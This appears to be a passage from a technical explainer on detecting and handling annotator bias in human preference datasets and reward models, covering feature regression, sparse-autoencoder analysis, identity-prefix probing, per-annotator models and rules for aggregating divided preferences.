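Juzek and Ward asked 201 participants from India to choose between two ChatGPT abstracts for the same study, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. Across these pairs, participants had no clear preference. When "delve" or one of its forms appeared in the first sentence, they chose the version without the words about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they chose the version with the words slightly more often, but the difference was well within chance.

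Participants may have recognised "delve" as a sign of AI writing, which annotators would not have done before ChatGPT made it famous. The researchers also acknowledge that forcing ChatGPT to include certain words probably made some abstracts worse. After they excluded inattentive participants, 607 useful judgements remained, too few to detect a small preference reliably. Results from Indian participants also can't show whether Nigerian annotators would favour the word.

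Juzek and Ward find it plausible that human feedback contributed, but for a different reason. Underpaid annotators in a hurry might treat sophisticated words as a sign of quality because checking the content takes longer. If so, working conditions would partly explain the overuse of "delve", and annotators from anywhere might have made the same choices. This explanation is also untested, since the researchers paid their participants an average of $15 an hour.

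### What would justify blaming the annotators?

A claim that annotators caused a reward model's bias should start with evidence that their choices show the same bias. For "delve", the best evidence would be the original preference pairs. If annotators chose continuations with "delve" more often than otherwise similar ones without it, the reward model could have learned that preference from their choices. If they didn't, the word's popularity must come from somewhere else, whatever the annotators' nationality.

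A developer would also have to separate the effect of these choices from that of the starting model. A reward model has no useful scores before training, so the developer can't compare its scores before and after. The developer can instead train several base models on the same pairs, and repeat this with pairs from other annotator pools. Suppose two pools judge the same continuations, and the table shows the bonus each resulting reward model gives to formal vocabulary.

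| Starting model | Trained on pool 1 | Trained on pool 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Changing the annotator pool changes the bonus by 0.4 with either starting model, and changing the starting model changes it by 0.3 with either pool. The developer can attribute the 0.4 difference to the annotators if it is larger than the difference between random halves of one pool. Christian and colleagues' experiment fills only one column of such a table. Ali and colleagues varied the annotators across seven starting models but did not compare them with random groups.

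This design would still miss a taste that both pools share. To detect one, the developer could remove pairs until formal continuations win half of their comparisons with informal ones, then retrain. If the bonus for formality disappears, it came from the choices, but if it remains, it probably came from the starting model or some other feature of the texts. Another clue is how the bias changes with more data. In Christian and colleagues' experiment, the difference the models had inherited shrank as the number of pairs grew. A bias that annotators introduce should instead grow at first, as the reward model trains on more of their choices.

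Even if the annotators' choices caused the bias, it could come from the instructions or a real difference in taste rather than from error.

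## How can annotator bias be found in a preference dataset?

If annotators caused a reward model's bias, the bias should appear in their choices. Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so researchers usually begin by looking for properties that chosen continuations have more often than rejected ones. When a dataset identifies its annotators, researchers can check whether they respond differently to those properties.

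### Testing features chosen in advance

The simplest method starts from a list of suspected features, such as bulleted lists, flattery or jargon. Researchers record which features each continuation has and fit a logistic regression, which predicts the choice from the differences between the two continuations:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,\big[f_k(y_1) - f_k(y_2)\big]\Big).$$

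Here $f_k(y)$ is 1 if continuation $y$ has feature $k$ and 0 otherwise. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that adds $\beta_k$ for each feature the continuation has. If lists have a coefficient of 0.4, annotators choosing between two otherwise equal continuations pick the one with a list about 60% of the time, since $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.6$. The effect is smaller when annotators already strongly prefer one continuation. A continuation that would be chosen 90% of the time without a list is chosen 93% of the time with one.

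If $n$ pairs have a list in exactly one continuation, the standard error of the coefficient is about $2/\sqrt{n}$. A coefficient of 0.4 is therefore two standard errors from zero when $n$ is about 100.

Researchers can look for group differences by replacing $\beta_k$ with $\beta_k + \delta_{k,g}$, where $g$ is the annotator's group. Suppose the coefficient for lists is 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in another group of the same size. The first group picks the list 60% of the time and the second 40%, but a regression on everyone's choices gives lists a coefficient of zero because the two preferences cancel out. Adding a term for the group alone wouldn't help, because it would only measure whether the group's members tend to pick the first continuation.

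Regression can also credit the wrong feature if it includes only one of two features that tend to occur together, such as lists and detail. And it can't reveal a feature that nobody thought to include. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier analyses that each started from specific features, including a 2023 analysis of sycophancy by Sharma, Tong and colleagues.

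Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied regression to a reward model's scores instead of people's choices. They used Anthropic's 160,800 published pairs and had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features. Two were the qualities that Anthropic wanted, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were qualities that a reward model might learn by accident. The regression was

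$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_k \beta_k f_k(t) + \varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is a text from pair $i$ and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the pair's two texts have in common. The coefficient $\beta_k$, which they call the feature imprint, is the number of points the reward model adds for the feature.

One study compared two OpenAssistant reward models. Both were trained on the same three datasets, but only one was also trained on Anthropic's data. The model without Anthropic's data scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than comparable harmful ones, while the model with it scored them 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence was also smaller with Anthropic's data, at 0.81 instead of 1.40. The two models' scores covered similar ranges, so a difference in scale can't explain these results. Because the model without Anthropic's data already gave meaningful scores, the comparison gives a better idea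 of what that data contributed than a single finished model could.

The second model still scored the rejected text higher in 26% of pairs. Both models did so in 18% of pairs, and only the second did in the other 8%. GPT-4 Turbo's labels often agreed with the models. Among pairs where its labels distinguished the two texts, they matched the annotators' choice in 86% of cases where both reward models did, but in only 34% of cases where neither did.

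Those disputed pairs are worth rereading, but they aren't proof of annotator error. The reward models and the labeller are all language models and may misjudge helpfulness in the same way. The labeller also gave both texts the same helpfulness and harmlessness labels in 73% of pairs. The texts in many of these pairs may be too similar for anyone to choose between reliably, and Revel and colleagues' manual checks support this.

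### Finding features nobody listed

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose the features. The method reverses Constitutional AI by going from choices to principles. The model reads a pair along with the annotator's choice and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The algorithm then groups similar suggestions from many pairs and keeps one from each group.

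The language model then applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for the first text, the second, or neither. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the politeness principle is relevant to 300, and its vote matches the annotator's choice in 180 of them. Its net contribution is 180 matches minus 120 mismatches, or 60. The algorithm drops principles that have a negative net contribution or are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by net contribution. As a final test, a language model uses the top few to predict choices it hasn't seen.

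Findeis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval, a dataset of 648 pairs with four annotators each. They reversed all the majority choices to imitate annotators whose tastes differ greatly from the language model's. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time. With principles it had extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed 66% of the time on 65 new ones. When they used 324 pairs for each step, agreement was 34% without principles and 61% with them. The method can therefore recover preferences that the language model doesn't share. However, a complete reversal is about the most obvious bias possible, so this test doesn't show that the method would detect a mild one.

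A principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found that quite different lists of principles could predict the same choices about equally well. They also found that a list's predictions depend on how its principles are combined, since one may favour brevity and another detail. They tried several ways of combining principles on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, with six combinations of models. A language model that read the whole list matched 64.5% of people's choices, and a simple majority vote of the principles matched 60.7%. The two methods agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

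A principle's wording can also be interpreted in more than one way. When two language models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which text it favoured in 73% of cases, while a model agreed with itself in 81%. Rewriting vague principles using examples on which they had failed raised the majority vote's agreement with a model that read the whole list to 78%, but improved that model's predictions by only about one percentage point. A developer who reads "annotators prefer confident replies" in such a list should look at the pairs behind it before acting on it.

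### Features from differences between replies

Movva and colleagues find the features first, then use a language model to name them. They compute an embedding of each reply, a long list of numbers that represents its content, and subtract one reply's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. Because only a few features can be active for each pair, each feature tends to capture a recognisable contrast, such as refusing versus answering.

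GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the contrast. A smaller model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard any feature whose description doesn't match its values. The method has not yet used the annotators' choices, so these steps show only which preferences a dataset could reveal, given how its replies vary. In PRISM, for example, replies differ in whether they engage with a sensitive question, while in Community Alignment they differ more in the advice and values they offer.

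The last step is a logistic regression of the choice on each feature, controlling for length. The table shows some of the results as changes in how often a reply wins.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
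| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Community Alignment | Gives practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

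Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes help a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Developers commonly pool these datasets, and so train one reward model on conflicting choices without any record of the conflict.

The researchers tested whether Chatbot Arena visitors' dislike of refusals affects reward model training. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one reply typically refused a harmful request and the other complied, and visitors usually chose the one that complied. A reward model trained on the original data scored 8.9% on the safety questions of the benchmark RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the choices in the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, and scores on other subjects changed little. This links the reward model's failure to particular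 choices in its training data, which a regression alone can't do.

Movva and colleagues also compared their method with Findeis and colleagues' older one, using each method's top ten features on five datasets. Of their own 50 features, 43 helped to predict choices, compared with 28 of the older method's 50. The older method missed the dislike of refusals on Chatbot Arena, but its broader principles still added some information, so the two methods can complement each other.

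Neither method gives a complete account of a dataset. Movva and colleagues measured prediction with AUC, the probability that a model can tell a pair in which the first reply won from a pair in which the second did. Guessing scores 0.5. Over the five datasets in the table of win rates, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model averaged 0.766. On Anthropic's data, the features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss most of what predicts those choices. The researchers had also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings represent correctness poorly. An analysis like this would therefore probably not reveal that an annotator pool often misses factual errors.

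### Probing a reward model trained on the data

Another approach is to train a reward model on the dataset and measure how its scores change when a text is altered in a controlled way. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) put short identity statements, such as "I am a woman" or "I am white", in front of the replies and left the rest of the text unchanged. If a reward model's scores depended only on the quality of a reply, such a statement should not affect them.

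They used two measures. For the first, the model compares two copies of the same reply, one with statement $p_1$ in front and the other with statement $p_2$. The *winrate deviation* is the share of replies for which the model prefers the copy with $p_1$, minus 0.5. For the second, they put $p_1$ in front of the chosen reply and $p_2$ in front of the rejected one. The *accuracy deviation* is the resulting change in how often the model agrees with the original choice.

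Four of the datasets came from Reddit forums, where readers' votes determine which of two comments counts as chosen. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B and trained on the legal advice forum matched readers' choices 79% of the time. When two copies of a comment differed only in an identity statement, the model scored "I am a woman" above no statement in 98.8% of cases and above "I am a man" in 90.5%. It scored "I am black" above "I am white" in 79.4%. The table shows the effect on accuracy.

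| In front of the chosen comment | In front of the rejected comment | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I am a woman" | Nothing | +9.0 |
| Nothing | "I am a woman" | −18.0 |
| Nothing | "I am a man" | −3.7 |
| Nothing | "I am black" | −15.2 |
| Nothing | "I am white" | −4.7 |

A high win rate can exaggerate the bias. The model preferred "I am a man" to no statement in 93% of cases, but the statement reduced accuracy by only 3.7 points. When two texts are otherwise identical, even a tiny bonus decides every comparison. The drop in accuracy better shows whether the bonus can outweigh a real difference in quality.

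On all four Reddit forums that Kumar and colleagues tested, models scored comments higher with "I am a woman" in front than with "I am a man" or no statement. On a forum about human resources, placing "I am a man" before the chosen comment and "I am a woman" before the rejected one lowered accuracy to 47%, below chance. Models trained on Anthropic's data instead scored text highest with no statement about gender. They also tended to score text higher with "I am white" than with "I am black", though the results for race were noisier. The statements changed accuracy by about ten points on average on the full Anthropic dataset, and by much less on its harmlessness pairs.

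Before any preference training, the researchers asked the base models which copy was better, to see whether the leanings came from them. Each base model had its own pattern, but after training on the Reddit data, they all favoured the same statements. This is good evidence that the leanings came from the dataset, although asking a language model a question doesn't measure quite the same thing as a reward model's score.

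These results don't show that Reddit's readers favour women. Few comments begin with a bare statement of identity, so the models were probably generalising from something else. For instance, comments that draw on personal experience often begin with "I am", and readers may vote for them. Kumar and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would account for why the models preferred any statement of identity to none, but not why they preferred women to men. To find out what readers did, researchers would have to check how often comments by people who identified themselves as women won in the training pairs.

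As a remedy, the researchers added three copies of each training pair with random identity statements and the original choice. Models trained on the larger dataset were much less affected by the statements, and their predictions matched readers' choices about as often as before. Training with random statements about race also somewhat reduced the effect of statements about gender, and vice versa.

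*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside a reward model and has GPT-4o describe the features it finds, one of which responds to ethical matters such as privacy. Such descriptions need checking. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) had two language models write texts that were high or low in the same six qualities, then used each model's texts to find a direction for each quality in a reward model's internal numbers. The two directions for "creativity" were almost the same, but those for "repetition" had little in common and even pointed slightly away from each other, although both sets of texts looked correct. A claim that a reward model favors repetition could therefore depend on which language model wrote the examples.

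### Do different annotators respond differently?

None of these methods needs to know who made a choice. With an identifier for each annotator, researchers can fit a separate coefficient for everyone. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment with the model

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_{k,j}\,z_k + \gamma\,\ell\big), \qquad \beta_{k,j} \sim N(\beta_k, \tau_k^2),$$

where $z_k$ is the difference between the replies on feature $k$, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\beta_{k,j}$ is annotator $j$'s own coefficient. The average over annotators is $\beta_k$, and $\tau_k$ measures how much they vary.

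Annotators differed most over formatting. For prose instead of a list, $\beta_k$ was −0.37 and $\tau_k$ was 0.42, about twice the next highest $\tau_k$. Most people preferred lists, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred prose. A pooled regression would have shown only the majority's preference. For mentions of food or outdoor activities, $\tau_k$ was about 0.07, so people hardly differed.

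The researchers also tested whether coefficients differed between demographic groups, using the term $\delta_{k,g}$. Preference for prose or lists varied with age, education and gender. Reactions to cultural or spiritual reflections and to sustainability varied with politics. Reactions to cautious choices that respect authority varied by country.

The standard errors in these group tests are probably too small because the tests, like Pei and Jurgens's analysis of offensiveness ratings, include no term for the individual annotator. Community Alignment has about 65 comparisons per person on average. Given that number and how much individuals varied in their preference for prose or lists, the standard errors for that feature should be about twice as large. The gender difference on it would then probably not be significant after correcting for the number of features tested. The political difference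 over cultural and spiritual reflections almost certainly would still be significant, since its p-value was about $10^{-13}$ and individuals varied less on that feature.

A difference in coefficients can also mean that groups understood the question differently. Suppose the instructions ask for the more helpful reply, and the regression gives these results:

| Feature | Coefficient in group A | Coefficient in group B |
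| --- | --- | --- |
| More detailed | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Warmer | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Groups A and B differ when one reply is more detailed and the other is warmer: group A picks the detailed reply 62% of the time, and group B picks it only 38% of the time. When one reply is both more detailed and warmer, each group chooses it 67% of the time, so comparing how often the groups agree on those pairs would not reveal this difference. Group A may read "helpful" as informative and group B may read it as supportive, or both groups may understand the word the same way but choose according to their own tastes.

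Researchers could narrow this down by asking the same annotators which reply is more detailed, which is warmer, and which they would rather receive. If the groups disagree about which reply is warmer, they perceive the texts differently. If they agree on warmth and on which reply they would rather receive, but disagree about which is more helpful, they probably interpret the word "helpful" differently. Clearer instructions could then remove the difference. None of the large preference datasets discussed here includes such a set of questions.

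### Looking for groups without demographic labels

Researchers can also let the choices define the groups. They estimate a reward for each annotator and look for annotators whose rewards are similar, whatever their age or politics. This depends on being able to estimate individual rewards in the first place. Eldagla and colleagues tested that by splitting each annotator's reward into a shared part and a personal part:

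$$r_j(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) + d_j(x,y).$$

If the personal part of the reward captures real differences between annotators, including it should improve predictions of held-out choices. On Community Alignment, leaving it out changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. In both Community Alignment and PRISM, the reward fitted to one annotator predicted another annotator's choices about as well as it predicted the first annotator's own. Restricting the Community Alignment analysis to annotators with at least 200 pairs didn't help.

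The method finds personal tastes when they are strong enough. In a test with 60 simulated annotators, the reward fitted to an annotator was about 40 percentage points more accurate for that annotator than a reward fitted to someone else. When the researchers gave two groups of annotators artificial, opposite preferences over PRISM's real replies, accuracy on new pairs rose from 54% to about 83%. Annotators in the real data therefore don't seem to fall into groups with strongly opposed tastes, at least not tastes that this reward model's internal numbers can represent.

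This result does not rule out differences between people. When Movva and colleagues adjusted only the coefficient for prose or lists, using up to 16 conversations per annotator, their predictions for those annotators' other conversations improved by up to 1.1%. A single number per person is much easier to estimate than a whole personal reward, so their test could detect a small difference that Eldagla and colleagues' test missed. The improvement was modest even for this feature, on which people varied most.

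Verhoeven and colleagues' measure of memorisation offers another way to find unusual annotators, though it can't separate unusual tastes from careless clicking.

### Separating annotators from prompts

If annotators judged different material, a difference in their choices may come from the material rather than from their biases. For example, one annotator might judge pairs of recipes and pick the longer reply 70% of the time, while another judges pairs of answers to quick factual questions and picks the longer one 50% of the time.

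| | Recipes | Quick facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator 1 | 70% | – |
| Annotator 2 | – | 50% |

The first annotator may like long replies more, or long replies may be more useful for recipes. Either could explain the 20-point difference. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because collecting more choices of the same kind would measure the difference more precisely but not show which cause produced it.

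Having the first annotator also judge the factual pairs separates the effect of the annotators from that of the prompts, provided the annotators differ by the same amount on both kinds of prompt. If the first annotator picks the longer reply in 70% of the factual pairs, the whole difference comes from the annotators. If the figure is 50%, it all comes from the prompts, and if it is 60%, each accounts for half. The smallest design that separates the two effects therefore has two annotators and two sets of pairs, with at least one set judged by both annotators. Each annotator needs to make many choices on each set they judge, because a few choices give only a rough estimate of a percentage.

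The fourth cell tests the assumption that the annotators differ by the same amount for recipes and facts. Suppose the first annotator picks the longer continuation 70% of the time for recipes and 60% for facts, and the second picks it 50% of the time for facts. Under the assumption, the second should pick the longer recipe 60% of the time. A figure of 80% would mean that the second annotator likes length more than the first for recipes and less for facts, and this kind of difference changes a reward model's ranking. Distinguishing it from random inconsistency would require some annotators to judge the same pairs twice.

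A study that compares groups of annotators needs at least two people in each group, and in practice far more. With one person per group, a difference between the groups could just be a difference between two individuals.

Random assignment can partly replace shared pairs. If every annotator receives a large random sample of the prompts, each gets a roughly similar mix of easy and difficult ones, so consistent differences between annotators become visible. But with only one choice per pair, researchers still can't tell whether a surprising choice comes from the pair itself, an unusual reaction by that annotator, or a mistake.

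In PRISM, participants started their own conversations, so prompts were not randomly assigned. Most of Community Alignment has the same weakness, although at least ten people judged each of its shared prompts. The difference in preference for prose or lists could therefore come partly from topics. People who often ask for stories will tend to choose prose, while those who often ask for travel plans will tend to choose lists. Movva and colleagues' test on each person's other conversations doesn't rule this out, because people may keep asking about the same things. Repeating the analysis on only the shared prompts would be a better test.

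Eldagla and colleagues gave all 60 of their simulated annotators the same pool of 1,200 replies. If they had written separate replies for each annotator, a reward model could have predicted every choice by recognising whom a reply was written for, without learning any personal taste. In 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two of the simulated annotators made opposite choices, which no single reward could reproduce.

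### When is a detected feature a bias?

A feature can predict annotators' choices without having influenced them. While preparing PRISM for their experiments, Eldagla and colleagues found a fault in other researchers' published code for processing it. The code stored each chosen reply as plain text but each rejected reply as a list, with brackets and quotation marks that no annotator had seen. A reward model could use the brackets to tell the two replies apart. Its accuracy on new pairs was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% once both replies had the same format.

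Other features do influence annotators, but for a good reason. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs behind the strong dislike of sustainability in Community Alignment, they found that people had asked for elegant outfits or help with building a website and one of the replies had lectured them about the environment, so it was sensible to choose the other. Hostility to environmental concerns seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model can still learn from these choices to penalise sustainability when a user asks about it.

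Researchers can test whether a feature itself sways annotators by adding it to a reply, changing nothing else, and asking people to choose again, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and length. In the sustainability case, they would also have to vary the prompt. If annotators reject environmental advice even when the user asked how to cut household emissions, irrelevance can't be the reason.

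An influence with the same regression coefficient could be a bias in one dataset and not in another, depending on the standard that the annotators were supposed to apply. Visitors to Chatbot Arena who preferred a harmful answer to a refusal had no instructions about safety and may have reported their preferences accurately. If a company's contractors made the same choices after being told to put harmlessness first, they would be making errors.

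## Can a reward represent more than one group?

An annotator pool can be unrepresentative, divided or both. If it is unrepresentative, the developer can give some groups' labels more weight. If it is divided, new weights may only change which group's preferences the reward favors. The developer can instead train a reward that differs from person to person, or one that records how much people disagree. But when everybody must receive the same continuation, the developer still has to choose a rule for settling the disagreement.

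### Giving each group its population share

Suppose a group makes up 30% of a model's users but supplied 10% of the labels. Its labels get a weight of 30/10, or 3, and everyone else's get 70/90, or about 0.78. Training multiplies the loss on each labeled pair by the weight of its label.

On one pair, the group chooses continuation A over continuation B 20% of the time, and everyone else does so 60% of the time. Without weights, A wins 56% of the comparisons and its reward is 0.24 higher than B's. With weights, A wins 48% and B's reward is 0.08 higher. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the starting model writes both equally often, the best policy writes A 92% of the time without weights and 31% of the time with them.

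Reweighting reverses the outcome here because opinion was closely balanced. If the group had chosen A 10% of the time and everyone else 90%, the best policy would still write A about 99.9% of the time after reweighting.

A weight of 3 also triples the effect of chance in which members of the group became annotators. In the table, the group supplied 100 labels, and 45 other people supplied 900. Within each group, individual annotators' rates of choosing A have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The last two columns give the standard error of A's overall win rate, in percentage points.

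| Annotators in the small group | Labels from each | Error without weights | Error with weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The weighted win rate of 48% comes from only two annotators, so the true rate could easily be above 50%. More labels from the same two people would barely help, because they would mostly improve the estimate of those two people's preferences. Weighting hides this problem by making the data appear to match the population.

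The gain on real data may also be small. When Sana and colleagues reweighted PRISM's participants to match the American population, the resulting model beat the unweighted one in only 52% of comparisons.

### Making the annotator an input

An annotator-conditioned reward $r(x,y,a)$ takes the annotator or group $a$ as an input along with the prompt $x$ and continuation $y$. The Bradley–Terry model then applies to each annotator or group separately.

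The input $a$ can be an identifying number, a list of traits, some earlier choices, or a statement of what the person wants. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, build each person's reward from a few base rewards that everybody shares:

$$r(x,y,a) = \sum_k w_{a,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

Everyone shares the same base rewards $\phi_k$, and only the weights $w_{a,k}$ differ between people. The researchers used two base rewards, so they need to estimate only two weights from a new person's choices.

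Suppose the base rewards measure detail and warmth, and a new person starts with a weight of 0.5 on each. In the first pair, one reply is a point more detailed and the other is a point warmer, so their scores are equal. If the person picks the warmer reply, a training step of size 0.4 changes the weights to 0.3 for detail and 0.7 for warmth. The predicted chance that this person picks the warmer reply in a similar pair rises from 50% to 60%. A second choice of the warmer reply raises it to 67%.

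Cai and colleagues also train the starting weights for this purpose, using a form of meta-learning. For each person in the training data, they adjust the weights using a tenth of that person's choices and measure how well the adjusted weights predict the rest. They then change the starting weights and the base rewards to improve these predictions.

### How much personal rewards gain

Cai and colleagues tested their method on 1,287 PRISM participants and on 40 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They left half the people out of the main training, then used some of their choices to place them. The table shows how often each kind of reward predicted a person's other choices.

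| Reward | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One reward for everybody | 64.4% | 67.8% |
| Six earlier versions of personalised rewards | 61.5% to 64.4% | 64.5% to 68.3% |
| Cai and colleagues, older text representation | 64.9% | 68.8% |
| Cai and colleagues, newer text representation | 65.3% | 69.6% |

None of the earlier methods beat the single reward on PRISM. The new method's best result is 0.9 percentage points above it, but part of that gain probably doesn't come from personalisation. The single reward appears to have used the older of two text representations, both taken from existing reward models. With the older representation, the new method's advantage is only half a point.

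In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a language model to read a person's earlier choices, describe that person, write a weighted list of criteria and score each reply against it. They used a version of PRISM that other researchers had filtered for pairs where personal taste seemed to matter. Their 8-billion-parameter model predicted 65.3% of choices, compared with 63.3% for a single reward model of the same size. Averaging 16 scores based on the person's own choices and eight based on similar people's choices raised accuracy to 68.1%.

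Most of that last improvement seems to come from averaging repeated scores. Accuracy was 67.7% with 32 scores based only on the person's own choices, and 57.7% with eight scores based only on similar people's choices. The person's own choices seem to matter a good deal, although a stranger's history could also make the model less accurate than no history would.

Demographic information helped much less. Before this training, the same language model predicted 52.0% of choices with no information about the person, 53.0% with demographics and 56.2% with earlier choices.

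The gains may be small because each person made few choices. According to *EXACT* (2026), PRISM has about 19.5 comparisons per participant, and only about ten for some. Even if someone judged 20 pairs that all differed in the same way, the standard error of their rate of choosing one kind of reply would be about 11 percentage points. *EXACT* also tested adding a separate set of weights to the model for each person. This method predicted 50% to 59% of choices, depending on the base model.

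A larger reward model isn't a reliable solution. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model did better than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family on all three reported scores. Good results on other tests may not carry over to real people. The three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) use constructed users, some defined by a preference for particular qualities and others by a combination of existing reward models. Eldagla and colleagues easily recovered such artificial preferences but found almost no personal component in the real choices.

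### Asking people what they want

Sometimes annotators disagree because the prompt leaves out important information. If someone asks why the sky is blue, the better reply depends on whether they are a physicist or a five-year-old. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the reward model this information as a context, which can be an instruction or a description of the user.

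They split the model's error into two parts. Let $d_c$ be the true difference in value between two continuations in the user's real context $c$, $\hat d_c$ the model's estimate in that context, and $\hat c$ the context the model assumes. Then

$$|d_c - \hat d_{\hat c}| \;\leq\; |d_c - \hat d_c| + |\hat d_c - \hat d_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain even if the model were given the context. The second is the error from assuming the wrong context, which a developer can reduce by asking the user about the context.

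Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses which reply is better. A reward model without the context chose correctly 51% of the time, which is close to guessing. With the context, accuracy rose to 86.7%, and further training on such examples raised it to 98.5%. These examples were deliberately clear, so real requests will be harder. They also report that a profile inferred from 16 to 32 choices can help with a range of prompts.

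Stated preferences also helped in a small experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. OpenAI's o3 correctly predicted 62.4% of choices in a sample from PRISM without information about the participant. Adding demographics gave 63.3%, and adding the participant's own description of how an AI should behave gave 64.2%. Combining that description with the participant's ratings of different qualities and an inferred profile gave 66.2%.

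### Finding groups nobody recorded

If a dataset contains no information about its annotators, the developer can assume that it mixes a fixed number of groups and estimate their rewards together:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of group $i$, and $w_i$ is its share of the choices. Dumoulin and colleagues tried this on their simulated coffee drinkers, whose pooled choices had produced lukewarm coffee. They trained two copies of a model together, with tiny random differences so that they could diverge. One copy learned the taste for iced coffee and the other the taste for hot, even though the data didn't record who made each choice.

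The method needs the number of groups in advance, and it failed when the researchers tried it on their annotators who liked short or long sentences. They call the general problem open.

Recording an anonymous ID for each annotator would make groups much easier to find. Suppose 70% of annotators choose blunt replies 90% of the time, and the other 30% choose them 10% of the time. Blunt replies win 66% of comparisons, the same as if every annotator chose them 66% of the time. But when the same person judges two such pairs, they make the same kind of choice both times in 82% of cases if there are two groups, compared with 55% if all annotators are alike.

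The groups that a mixture finds are unlabeled. One could consist of religious people, people who dislike bulleted lists, or people who click on the first reply. The developer has to examine a group's choices before deciding whether it deserves representation.

The mixture also doesn't determine what to serve a person whose group is unknown. Dumoulin and colleagues' combined model served iced coffee about 40% of the time and hot coffee otherwise, matching the groups' shares. This avoids lukewarm coffee, but a person who likes iced coffee still gets hot coffee about 60% of the time.

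### One continuation for everybody

A developer with a separate reward for each group can see when the groups disagree but still has to settle the disagreement. The table gives two groups' rewards for three continuations.

| Continuation | Group 1 (70% of people) | Group 2 (30%) | Average | Lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

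If the policy maximises the average reward and the KL penalty is small, it will nearly always write A. Group 2 then gets no benefit from having its own reward. Pitis and colleagues point out that separate rewards at least let the developer choose the rule openly, for example average utility or the vote of a selected jury, whereas the standard fit implicitly uses the Borda count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a distributional reward, which gives each continuation a spread of scores instead of one. In this example, A would have a mean of 2.1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4, and C would have a mean of 1.8 and no spread. The developer can see that A is divisive, but must still reduce each spread to a single number to train a policy. Using the mean leads the policy to write A, while using the score at the tenth percentile leads it to write C.

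The spread also doesn't show who disagrees. A and B have the same standard deviation, although one group prefers A and the other prefers B. A wide spread could also come from a single group of annotators whose individual preferences change from day to day.

Another rule is to maximise the reward of the worst-off group, as Chakraborty and colleagues proposed:

$$\max_\pi \Big(\min_u \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)\Big),$$

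where $u$ ranges over the groups. With a small penalty, this policy mostly writes C, which is worth 1.8 to each group. If C were worth only 1 to each group, the rule would instead favour writing A half the time and B half the time, because each group would then average 1.5. Both groups would do equally well on average, but every individual continuation would disappoint one of them.

Identifying the worst-off group also requires a common scale, which preference pairs don't provide. Adding 3 to all of group 2's rewards doesn't change the choices the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But it raises the lowest reward for A to 3, while the lowest for C stays at 1.8, so the rule now selects A. The developer must set a zero point for each group, such as the average reward of the starting model's continuations, and this decision can determine the result.

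Cai and colleagues apply a related idea to training the reward model itself, giving more weight to people whose choices it predicts badly. This raised accuracy from 37.2% to 37.9% for the worst-predicted tenth of new PRISM participants, and from 64.5% to 64.9% overall. The extra weight doesn't give these people more say in what a shared policy writes. It also goes to people who click at random, since their choices are hard to predict too.

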